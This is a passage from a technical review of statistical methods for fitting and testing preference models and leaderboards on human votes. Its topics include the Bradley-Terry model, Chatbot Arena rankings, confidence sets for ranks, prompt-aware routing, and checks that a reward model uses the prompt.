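accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · complexity / (k² · connectivity).

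The last term limits the share of pairs on which the error reaches k. Complexity is larger for more flexible models and falls as votes accumulate, and D is a constant. Nobody can calculate a sample size from the bound, because D and the true margins are unknown. The bound also assumes that the true scores exist and that the model can represent them.

In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied the distribution of the losing responses. When almost all of them were very bad or almost all were very good, connectivity fell from about 3.3 to below 0.04 and accuracy was poor. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Spacing the true scores evenly, which widened the smallest margins, also improved accuracy when there were few votes.

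They then fitted linear reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested them all on response pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite smaller margins, which supports the idea that connectivity matters. But the test compared only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracies don't measure agreement with people. The connectivity estimates also look unreliable. By the definition used for this test, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution,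 but UltraFeedback's estimated connectivity to its own test set was below 0.001. Sampling error in the thousands of embedding directions could explain this.

Someone collecting new votes can choose pairs as the results come in. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for ranking students' essays. Its model gives each item a probability distribution over possible scores, which keeps estimates stable when comparisons are sparse. With low or moderate noise, choosing the pair whose outcome was most uncertain recovered the ranking best. With the most noise, choosing the pair that would most improve the separation between scores worked better. The paper's proof that the estimates converge requires picking some pairs at random, which also protects against leaving parts of the graph unconnected. The paper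 does not test scores that depend on a prompt.

### When each response has only one comparison

A typical reward-modelling dataset has too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such datasets with Chatbot Arena, which had 1.7 million votes on 130 systems. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons and the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs. Estimating those scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

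A reward model avoids this because votes on similar texts help estimate each text's score. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true score is a smooth function of an embedding of the prompt and response, a suitable neural network's predicted probabilities converge to the true ones as votes accumulate. The score differences then converge too, so the network recovers the scores up to an additive constant. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, this constant can differ between prompts.

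The theorem is little help in judging how many votes are enough. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error bound falls as n^(−a/(a + d)), where n is the number of votes, d is the length of the embedding, and a is larger for smoother scores. With a = 4 and d = 100, halving the bound takes about 67 million times as many votes. Reward models learn from far fewer votes than this bound suggests, presumably because a language model's embeddings already represent much of what makes a response good.

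Sun and colleagues also argue that the exact differences between scores don't matter for many uses. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the best needs only scores that put them in the right order. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 lead to the same choice as scores of 10, 2 and 1. Predicting votes also requires accurate differences, because the first set of scores gives the best response a 73% chance of beating the second-best, while the other set gives it more than 99.9%.

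If only the ranking of responses matters, an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model. The developer labels every winning response 1 and every losing response 0, ignores which responses were paired, and trains the classifier to predict the label from one prompt and response. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the score. This works with standard methods such as decision trees, but because it ignores the opponent, a win over an excellent response counts the same as a win over a terrible one.

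### Comparing responses to different prompts

The model does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would connect the isolated pairs and determine the prompt offsets. Sun and colleagues also prove, for a broad class of score distributions, that responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than responses to the same prompt. If annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, their votes will be more accurate across prompts than within one.

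They tested the classifier and the cross-prompt comparisons in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two sets of prompts. Existing reward models took the place of annotators, with simulated error rates of 5% to 38%. They judged each fitted model by using it to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt and measuring how highly the substitute annotator scored that response.

Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as wrong labels became more common. Comparing responses to different prompts also gave better results than comparing responses to the same prompt. This advantage was large when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, and mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten. Two randomly drawn responses were about as close in quality as the similar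 pairs, so the advantage could matter in practice.

These results don't show that people can make such comparisons, because the simulated annotator has a score for every response and can always choose between a poem and a piece of tax advice. A person may find the question meaningless or vote for the more interesting prompt. The simulated annotator's scores may also contain arbitrary offsets, which would decide many of the votes. A small trial in which several people judge the same cross-prompt pairs would show whether they agree often enough for these votes to be useful.

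### Confidence sets for a ranking on one kind of prompt

Even when the votes determine the scores in principle, a finite number of votes leaves the ranking uncertain. Avelar Menendez and colleagues use a five-step method to calculate which ranks are compatible with the votes for a given prompt.

1. Fit the scores and use a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on resampled data, to estimate how the errors in the parameters vary together.
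2. For the prompt of interest, calculate the score difference and its standard error for every pair of systems.
3. Simulate errors for all these pairs at once, record the largest relative to its standard error, and find the value t that this maximum exceeds only 5% of the time.
4. Give each difference an interval of t standard errors on either side. The order of a pair is resolved if its interval excludes zero.
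5. Count the systems resolved as better and those resolved as worse than the system in question.

If two of ten systems are resolved as better and three as worse, the system ranks somewhere from third to seventh.

The third step corrects for making many comparisons. To rank one system among ten, an analyst compares it with nine others. If the errors were independent, the critical value t would be about 2.77 instead of the usual 1.96. For a difference of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.15, the interval would exclude zero in a single comparison, but here it runs from −0.02 to 0.82, so the order of the two systems remains unresolved. A confidence set for the ranks of all ten systems at once must account for 45 pairs, so it is wider still.

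Avelar Menendez and colleagues used this method for the Arena rankings mentioned earlier, which cover ten systems and ten prompt tags. They started from about 140,000 votes and left out ties. The table gives the estimated rank for prompts with a single tag, followed by the 95% interval. The "Specificity" tag marks prompts that ask for something specific.

| System | Specificity | Creativity | Code | Mathematics |
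|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 1 (1 to 1) | 1 (1 to 2) | 5 (3 to 8) | 2 (1 to 7) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3 (2 to 9) | 3 (2 to 7) | 2 (1 to 4) | 3 (1 to 7) |
| Qwen-Max | 10 (6 to 10) | 4 (2 to 9) | 1 (1 to 4) | 1 (1 to 7) |
| Nova-Pro | 8 (2 to 10) | 10 (10 to 10) | 10 (9 to 10) | 9 (7 to 10) |

Of the 100 intervals, one for each system on each tag, 77 cover six or more of the ten ranks. Only two contain a single rank, with Grok-4 first on specificity and Nova-Pro last on creativity. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rank, so about five of the 100 may be wrong, which is reason for some caution about the most striking result in such a table.

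The single-tag results also depend on the linear form of the score. They describe a prompt that has one tag and none of the others, but Arena prompts often have several, and the model adds those tags' effects. Grok-4 ranks fifth for code alone, but for a combination of six tags that represents complex coding, its rank interval contains only tenth place. If the tags' effects don't add up this way, these intervals can miss the true rank more than 5% of the time. They may also be too narrow because the researchers treated successive turns of a conversation as independent.

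When five older systems were ranked separately for different prompt lengths, the votes were enough to determine first, second and last place for prompts of 14 to 88 tokens. Beyond 1,127 tokens, the intervals were so wide that any system could have had any rank. When the ranks are this uncertain, Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest choosing a system by cost or speed instead.

### How few votes can change first place

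Confidence sets describe the uncertainty from random sampling. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of a global ranking. Trying every set would take far too long, so the paper estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two systems, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ranking to confirm the change. This method may miss a smaller set.

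| Human votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Both votes were losses to much lower-ranked systems, in 43rd and 45th place. The Bradley-Terry model gave these outcomes a low probability, so each one lowered GPT-4-1106-preview's score about twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent would have.

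The two leading systems, both versions of GPT-4, had almost the same score, so two votes could decide their order but not the whole leaderboard. Removing two votes at random would rarely swap them. Confidence intervals do not fully protect against this sensitivity to a few votes. In some arenas the intervals had put one system alone in first place, but removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead.

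Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged responses to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six systems, which may be further apart. A ranking for one kind of prompt uses fewer votes than a global ranking, so a few odd votes can matter more. The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. It identifies the influential votes, so an analyst can see whether they look like mistakes.

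## Testing the model on held-out human votes

A contextual model justifies its extra parameters only if it predicts new votes better than a global ranking does. Analysts test this on held-out votes, and how they choose those votes determines what the result means.

### Setting up the comparison

The held-out votes should come from prompts that neither model saw in training. Prompts on Arena seldom recur, so a random split of its votes nearly achieves this. The exceptions are later rounds of a conversation and a few popular puzzles. If the first round of a conversation is in the training data and the second is in the test data, a large network can use what it learned about that voter's taste on that subject. Keeping each conversation, and each group of near-identical prompts, on one side of the split prevents this.

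*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used three other splits, which test different things, on a log of 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 systems.

| Votes held out | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all votes | Predictions for familiar pairs in a familiar period |
| All votes on a fifth of the pairs | Whether the scores carry over to pairs nobody compared |
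| The next tenth of the votes in time | Whether the scores still hold for later voters and prompts |

A contextual model needs at least the split by prompt. The split by time comes closest to how people will use the model.

Both models must train on the same votes and treat ties the same way. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks systems on questions about scientific literature, enters every vote twice and counts a tie once as a win for each side. The two entries for a tie have an average log loss of at least 0.693 whatever a model predicts, so all models look similar on a test set with many ties. Dropping ties avoids this problem. An analyst can also predict ties as separate outcomes, but then guessing uniformly gives a loss of ln 3 = 1.099 with one kind of tie and ln 4 = 1.386 with all four of Arena's buttons, so these losses are not comparable with the 0.693 from a coin flip.

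Log loss is a better main measure than accuracy, which ignores how confident each prediction was. The analyst takes the difference between the two models' losses on each vote and averages these differences to get the contextual model's gain. Suppose the systems are closely matched, the contextual model is right, and the two models' log-odds typically differ by δ. The average gain is about δ²/8, and the differences on individual votes have a standard deviation of about δ/2. A gain of g therefore takes about 8/g independent votes to exceed two standard errors, which is 800 votes for a gain of 0.01 and 8,000 for 0.001.

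If some prompts have several votes, the error margin should account for the dependence between those votes, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *OSCAR*. They studied AI judges, one of which chose the first response shown more than 99% of the time, and found that a term for display order lowered held-out log loss by 14% to 23%. Frick and colleagues found minimal left-right bias among Arena's human voters, so the term matters less there, but including it in only one of the two models would still make the comparison unfair.

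The minimum baselines are a coin toss and the global ranking. A separate ranking for each category is a useful third baseline, because it shows whether using the full prompt predicts votes better than using only its category.

### How predictable the votes are

Annotators disagree, so no model can predict every vote. A model's accuracy is usually compared with how often two annotators pick the same response, but the best possible accuracy is normally higher. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, two chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that predicts the majority's choice is right 80% of the time.

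When the majority's size varies between pairs, the agreement rate gives only a range for the ceiling. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and let m = |2p − 1| be the majority's lead. The agreement rate a equals (1 + average of m²)/2, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + average of m)/2. Because m lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of m² and at most the square root of that average. The ceiling therefore lies between

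a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

The lower end applies if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper end applies if the majority is the same size on every pair. The same reasoning gives a range for the lowest possible log loss.

| Two annotators agree | Best possible accuracy | Lowest possible log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% to 72% | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| 70% | 70% to 82% | 0.42 to 0.48 |
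| 80% | 80% to 89% | 0.28 to 0.35 |

OpenAI reported in its 2022 InstructGPT paper that its training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This puts the maximum accuracy of a model with no information about the individual annotator between 73% and 84%. A model with that information could exceed this limit.

Arena's data has only one vote per prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how often two voters agree. Showing 500 of the held-out pairs to a second voter would give an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points.

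A model that scores systems has a lower maximum accuracy than a reward model because it does not use the responses, and the maximum is lower still if the model also ignores the prompt. In the data of Moondra and colleagues, the more successful system in each pair won about 64% of the decisive votes overall, so a model that always predicts the same winner for a pair can't be right more often than that. Part of this lead is due to chance, because with about 67 decisive votes per pair, two equally good systems would typically split them about 55% to 45%.

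### Prompt-to-Leaderboard's predictions

The main evidence that prompt-dependent scores predict human votes better comes from Prompt-to-Leaderboard. Frick and colleagues trained six versions of it, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, for one epoch each on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 systems. They tested these versions on 41,507 other votes covering 34 widely used systems. They compared the results with two baselines, a model that gave every outcome the same probability and a single leaderboard that ignored the prompt.

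All six networks predicted the held-out votes better than the leaderboard did. The best network's improvement over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over guessing. The loss also fell as the networks grew and as they trained on more votes. Frick and colleagues describe this trend as a power law like the one for language models.

A gain several times that of a leaderboard is smaller than it sounds, because a leaderboard predicts Arena votes only slightly better than guessing. In the tests by Bakshi and colleagues, a global ranking had a loss of about 1.05 over three outcomes, compared with 1.099 for guessing. One reason is that Arena tends to pair systems of similar strength. When the better system wins 55% of the time, predicting that exact probability lowers the loss by only 0.005 compared with a coin flip. At 73%, it would lower the loss by 0.11. On a site that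 paired systems at random, the global ranking would gain more over guessing, so the ratio would be smaller.

The comparison also measures more than the ability to pick a winner. Frick and colleagues plot losses on a scale from 1.15 to 1.35. Guessing among three outcomes would give a loss of only 1.099, so these must be losses over all four of Arena's voting options. A network can lower such a loss by predicting which prompts lead to ties or to two bad answers. Suppose that on half of the prompts, 50% of votes have no winner, and on the other half, 10% do. Distinguishing the two kinds of prompt lowers the loss by 0.10 per vote, even if the network cannot predict which system is better. That is about twice the improvement of the global ranking over guessing in Bakshi and colleagues' data.

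A contextual model could lower the loss mostly by predicting ties better, as happened with a different extension of the model. Bakshi and colleagues added six parameters to the global ranking to describe pairs of related systems, such as two versions of GPT-4. On a random fifth of the votes, this lowered the three-outcome loss by 0.00096, and the parameters for ties alone accounted for 0.00091 of that. A test of a contextual model should therefore report the loss on decisive (non-tie) votes separately. For those votes, the prediction should be the first system's chance of winning divided by the chance that either system wins.

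Frick and colleagues also tested the combined rankings that their method produces for whole categories. They compared the win probabilities from each combined ranking with those from a ranking fitted directly to held-out votes in the same category. As they added prompts, the average gap between the two levelled off at about 0.025 for Chinese and 0.015 for mathematics. A ranking fitted to the category's training votes does no better, because the held-out ranking also has sampling error.

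This supports using the method for sets of prompts, but it is a weak test of the scores for single prompts, because a network that returned the same ranking for every mathematics prompt could pass it. With more training data, the networks' rankings for single prompts moved further from the category's ranking, while the combined ranking stayed accurate. This should happen if the networks are learning real differences between prompts, but only the losses on individual votes can confirm that they are.

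### The live routing test

If a contextual model correctly predicts which system is best for each prompt, a router that follows its predictions should beat any individual system. Frick and colleagues tested this by putting four routers on Chatbot Arena, where visitors judged them like any other system. Each router sent every prompt to whichever of 34 systems had the highest score for that prompt. Visitors cast 8,616 votes comparing the routers with public systems.

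All four routers scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single system available to them, which had 1364 points. The router with 1.5 billion parameters scored 1389 and reached first place on the site in January 2025. A lead of 25 points on Arena's scale corresponds to a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)) = 0.536,

or about 54%. The routers' advantage was larger where single systems are weak. When each competitor was represented by its score in its worst category, the best router led by 51 points, which is a win rate of 57%.

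If the votes were divided equally, each router had about 2,150, which gives its score a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a 25-point lead from zero, but not to rank the routers. Frick and colleagues attribute the strong result of the 1.5-billion-parameter version to chance, since larger networks otherwise did better. The 25-point lead is that of the best of four routers, so it probably overstates what a new router would achieve.

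The live test resolves the doubt about ties, because a router has to choose better systems to gain votes and can't do so just by predicting which prompts end in a tie. But the test depends only on which system the model ranks first for each prompt, not on the probabilities it predicts. Suppose the best system for a prompt wins 60% of its votes against the runner-up, and the model triples every score difference. The router makes the same choices, but the model now predicts 77% and has a log loss of 0.746, which is worse than always predicting 50%. Also, if one system is best on every prompt, a model can predict votes very well and still be useless for routing.

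The result also does not show that the router needed detailed information from each prompt. The 7-billion-parameter network sent 31% of mathematics prompts but only 2% of creative ones to OpenAI's o1, and it sent 14% of mathematics prompts and 37% of creative ones to Gemini-exp-1206. A router that looked up the best system for each category would capture some of this advantage and would be a strong baseline. The network's choices also varied considerably within each category, so it was using more than the category.

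Frick and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, the router chose among seven systems under a limit on the average cost per prompt, and it scored higher than individual systems of similar cost. The other used LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively checkable answers. The largest network chose a system for each question and scored 59.3, higher than any of those systems alone. Voters did not score the answers, so the network's choices reflected some differences in correctness as well as in what visitors like.

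### Separate rankings for language, task and time

Moondra and colleagues selected a small "portfolio" of rankings that together cover most votes. They chose from their global ranking and the 388 subgroup rankings described earlier, which draw on votes in 116 languages. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a probability at or above a chosen threshold, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. At one threshold, five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

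The method scores the rankings on the same votes they were trained on and decides which ranking applies to a vote only after seeing who won, so it does not test prediction. For example, one ranking could put the 52 systems in any order, with enormous gaps between the scores, and a second could reverse that order. For every vote, one of the two would give the winner a probability close to 100%. Together they would cover every vote at any threshold, even though they can't predict who will win.

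The rankings the search chose also suggest noise. At a threshold of 65%, it chose those for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. At 95%, one of the seven it chose was for prompts in Latin. Small groups tend to produce extreme scores by chance, and extreme scores increase coverage.

A better argument that language matters is that grouping votes by language before fitting the rankings spreads the systems' scores much further apart than grouping them by task, by hour or at random. Moondra and colleagues interpret a wide spread as agreement among voters. The comparison with random groups could rule out chance as the explanation only if those groups were as small as the language groups.

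The study also understates how much the global ranking predicts. It converts a 50-point gap between the first and fiftieth systems on Arena's website into a win rate of 53%, but the correct figure on the Elo scale is 57%. The published formula for coverage contains the same mistake, which pulls every prediction towards 50%. The study reports that the global ranking gives the winner a 70% chance on only about a tenth of votes. That share is too low if the software also used this formula. Even so, a correct model would rarely predict 70% for closely matched systems.

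A proper test of the same idea would be easy to run. One could choose the ranking for each held-out vote using only the prompt's language and task, then compare the log loss with that of the global ranking.

### Reward models on human judgements

Reward models score the responses themselves, so they should predict votes better than a model that scores systems. But many of their published accuracies, including those from Razin and colleagues' chat tests and from Pukdee and colleagues, measure agreement with AI labels rather than human ones.

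OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT, an older example with human labels, predicted about 72% of the comparisons made by annotators who had contributed training data and about 70% of those made by annotators who had not. The first figure almost equals the rate at which annotators agreed with one another, but by the calculation above, the best possible accuracy could still have been more than ten percentage points higher. If a model will serve people who did not label the data, the test should hold out annotators as well as prompts, because accuracy can be lower for new annotators, as it was here.

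*Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a small contest to predict human preferences on five criteria. The contest used 1,242 comparisons of responses to 125 instructions. Annotators judged each pair separately for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion they could choose either response, "both are good" or "both are bad", so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

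| Entry | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbaNexAI (prompted language model, similar examples supplied) | 46% | 30% | 75% | 94% | 39% |
| FHS (trained classifier, one output per criterion, late entry) | 51% | 44% | 81% | 83% | 10% |
| UTK (fine-tuned language model) | 40% | 33% | 39% | 49% | 33% |
| Organisers' baseline (prompted language model) | 34% | 29% | 18% | 18% | 50% |

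The 94% score for safety is probably weak evidence of skill. Most responses to ordinary instructions are harmless, so annotators may have chosen "both are good" nearly every time. If so, an entry that always predicted this answer would score just as well. Comparing the entries with a baseline that always predicts the most common answer would test this. On overall quality, the closest equivalent to an Arena vote, no contestant matched the organisers' untrained baseline.

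None of the entries was a Bradley-Terry reward model, and three teams are too few to show what the best current methods achieve. Large language models acting as judges do much better in other settings. Bakshi and colleagues cite 2023 research in which strong models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

### Training the same model without the prompt

For models that score systems, comparing Prompt-to-Leaderboard with a single leaderboard already shows how much the prompt helps predict votes, because a network without the prompt as input can only produce one global ranking.

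A reward model that isn't given the prompt still scores the text of the response, which usually reveals a lot about what the person asked for. A poem about a goldfish almost certainly answers a request for one. A context-free score can therefore be quite accurate by preferring clear, complete and polite text. InstructGPT's 72% accuracy comes from models that were given the prompt, so it doesn't measure how much the prompt contributed.

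Measuring this requires training the same network twice on the same human votes, once with the prompt and once with the response alone. Everything else should stay the same, including the number of epochs and the effort spent on tuning. The difference in log loss on held-out votes is then the value of the prompt beyond what the response reveals. (Removing the prompt from a model that trained with it is a different experiment, because that model never had a chance to adapt.)

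The average difference in accuracy between the two models could be small and still matter. Suppose the response alone is enough to judge 80% of pairs, and both models get 75% of those right. On the other 20%, the model that sees the prompt is still right 75% of the time, while the context-free model can only guess and is right 50% of the time. Their overall accuracies would be 75% and 70%. A developer who looked only at that five-point gap might decide that the prompt hardly matters, although the context-free model does no better than chance on a fifth of the data. Those are the pairs where both responses are well written but only one does what the person asked, so their results are worth reporting separately.

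With 1,000 held-out votes, a five-point gap in accuracy between two models would normally be distinguishable from noise. If the models disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points.

### Limits of the Arena evidence

Because each prompt on Arena usually has one voter, a model can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the person who wrote it. A prompt in Thai shows both that the answer should be in Thai and that the voter probably reads Thai. If Thai speakers on Arena prefer short answers, a network can learn to favour systems that give short answers to Thai prompts. It would then predict Arena's votes correctly, but its predictions might fail for a company whose Thai-speaking customers have different preferences. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that, without voters' identities, they can't distinguish differences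 between people from one person's inconsistency. Collecting votes from several people on each of a few hundred prompts would help.

The votes also depend on which systems Arena shows. According to Bakshi and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents uneven sampling and private testing on the site. Systems that appear more often have better-estimated scores and make up more of a random test set, so the average loss mostly reflects how well the model predicts votes on those systems. Reporting the loss for each system would show whether the contextual model also helps with systems that appear less often.

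Errors in category labels make the prompt seem to matter less than it does. Suppose system A wins 80% of coding votes and 30% of poetry votes, but a fifth of the prompts in each category belong in the other. The measured win rates are then 70% and 40%, a difference of 30 points instead of 50. A network that reads the prompt doesn't depend on the labels, so part of its advantage over category rankings may come from labeling errors.

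A model with a coarse context may also make systematic errors in predicting votes between similar systems. In Arena's log, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other systems implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern across related systems in general. Letting the scores vary across 20 topics did not remove it, and the researchers could not test whether a separate score for each prompt would.

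All of Prompt-to-Leaderboard's results are for systems that their developers have since replaced. The gain from using the prompt depends on how much systems' strengths differ, so it may be larger or smaller for current systems. Effects measured on old votes don't always carry over to newer ones. When Bakshi and colleagues took their correction for related systems from votes up to August 2024 and applied it unchanged to votes from April to July 2025, they could not distinguish its effect on predicting winners from zero.

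A buyer choosing between two current systems may not need any of these models. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two systems were enough to estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points. If those votes are on the buyer's own prompts, the buyer also doesn't have to assume that Arena's visitors resemble their users.

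## Checking that the fitted model uses the prompt

A reward model that receives the prompt can ignore it and still predict held-out votes fairly well, because the held-out pairs contain the same shortcuts as the training pairs. Training a second network on the responses alone, as described earlier, measures how much the prompt adds on average. The checks in this section work on an already trained network, keeping the responses fixed and changing only the prompt.

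### Why a model can learn to ignore the prompt

In most training data both responses answer the same prompt, so both are on topic. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that winning and losing responses were both close to the prompt in meaning, and that this closeness did little to distinguish them. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response. On 300 preference pairs, the winning response gave the better reconstruction 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Learning to recognise on-topic responses would therefore help a model predict very few of these preferences.

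Length and formatting predict votes. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use the term "context-free artifacts" for response features that influence the vote regardless of the prompt. In about 60% of their 700,000 training comparisons, the winning response was longer. If the share were 80%, a model could be right 80% of the time by always picking the response with more tokens.

Cross-entropy does not discourage a model from ignoring the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that different training examples usually contain different pairs of responses, so each pair appears with only one prompt. A context-free score can therefore lower the training loss by widening the difference in every pair. Suppose an accountant asks how depreciation works, and a technical answer beats a plain one. "Technical answers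 win" and "technical answers win when an accountant asks" fit this vote equally well. They make opposite predictions when a twelve-year-old asks, but the data do not contain that prompt with these two answers. Liu and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where an artefact and real quality are perfectly correlated, no number of votes can show whether the artefact has an effect of its own.

### Deleting, swapping and reversing

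| Check | What changes | Result for a context-free score | Result for a score that uses the prompt well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The prompt is missing | Same scores, same ranking | The ranking may change, but need not |
| Swap | A prompt from another example takes its place | Same score difference | The difference shrinks, since neither response is on topic |
| Reversal | The new prompt makes the other response better | Same winner, so right half the time | The winner changes |

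The easiest check is to delete the prompt and see whether the model ranks the responses differently, but the result is also the hardest to interpret. The ranking may stay the same because the responses reveal what the person asked, or it may change because the model never learned to score a response without a prompt.

Replacing the prompt with an unrelated one tests whether the model uses it, without leaving the input incomplete. Mao and colleagues ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, using two of the datasets it was trained on. They replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset and recalculated the score differences, which stayed centred on their original values. The model still strongly preferred the original winner when neither response had anything to do with the new prompt. Some difference is reasonable, because a person might prefer the clearer of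 two irrelevant answers, but it should be much smaller than with the original prompt.

Mao and colleagues also define how much of a score difference is prompt-free. Let d(x) be the difference between two responses' scores under prompt x. The prompt-free part is the constant g for which

average of logistic( d(x) − g ) = 1/2,

where the average gives more weight to prompts that were likelier to produce these responses. Suppose the technical answer scores 3 points above the plain one when an accountant asks and 1 point below it when a child asks, and the two prompts are equally likely. Then g = 1, because logistic(2) and logistic(−2) average one half. The model favours the technical answer by 1 regardless of who asks, and the prompt moves the difference by 2 in either direction. For a context-free score, d(x) is the same under every prompt, so g equals the whole difference.

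The clearest test uses two prompts that reverse people's preference between the same two responses, A and B. A context-free score that ranks A above B does so under both prompts, so it is right under one and wrong under the other. Its accuracy on these comparisons is exactly 50%, however well it predicts ordinary votes. The test is difficult to set up because someone has to write the prompts and confirm that people's preferences reverse.

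### Deleting the question from mathematics problems

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran deletion and swap checks on reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. These models were trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, not on human preferences. For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and the reward model picked one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged across four test sets.

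| Reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question deleted | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama, scores final outcomes, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The two Llama models kept 70% to 80% of their benefit without the question. Deleting the question also changed the Skywork model's ranking of solutions less than swapping it did, and less than removing the first half of each solution.

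Despite this evidence, the last column shows that the models do use the question. With the wrong question, selecting with the Llama models gave slightly worse solutions than no selection. A model that ignored the question would have made the same choices in every column. A likely explanation is that a written solution repeats most of the problem, so the model doesn't need the question, but a conflicting question changes its choices.

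Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. This changed the scores more than deleting or swapping the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A good model's scores should change a lot here, because the new numbers make nearly every old solution wrong. Xu and colleagues measured the effect only on scores, not on rankings, which could stay the same if all the scores fell together.

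These results may not carry over to models of human votes. Voters may prefer a long, confident solution even when its answer is wrong, whereas correctness labels would mark it as wrong. A model fitted to votes may therefore rely more on style than one fitted to correctness labels.

### An error bound for unstated context

A prompt can also leave out what decides the preference. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate the resulting error into two parts. Let z be a possible context, such as the asker's expertise, and let p(z) be its true probability given the prompt. Let D(z) be the true score difference between two responses in that context. They define the right difference for the prompt as the average, D = Σ p(z) · D(z). A model has its own estimates q(z) and E(z), which give E = Σ q(z) · E(z). Adding and subtracting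 Σ p(z) · E(z), then applying the triangle inequality, gives

|D − E| ≤ Σ p(z) · |D(z) − E(z)| + Σ |E(z)| · |p(z) − q(z)|.

One sum is the error in judging responses within each context, and the other is the error in inferring the context.

Suppose experts and beginners are equally likely to ask, and the technical answer's lead is 2 for experts and −2 for beginners, so D = 0. A model estimates these leads as 1.5 and −1.5 but puts the share of experts at 80%. Its estimate of D is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the bound is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. If the prompt identifies the asker as an expert, the inference error disappears and the error is 0.5.

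The bound uses the average score difference as the target, but cross-entropy fits average vote rates, which can imply a different score difference, as in the earlier example of coding and poetry prompts. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining where errors come from than for predicting the result of training on votes. It also suggests that asking annotators to write down the context they assumed could help as much as asking for more votes, if models can judge well when given the context.

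### Reversing the preference by changing the context

To test that condition, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which switching between two contexts reverses which of two responses is preferred. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. The context is either a short criterion, such as including verified nutritional facts, or a scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class.

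| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
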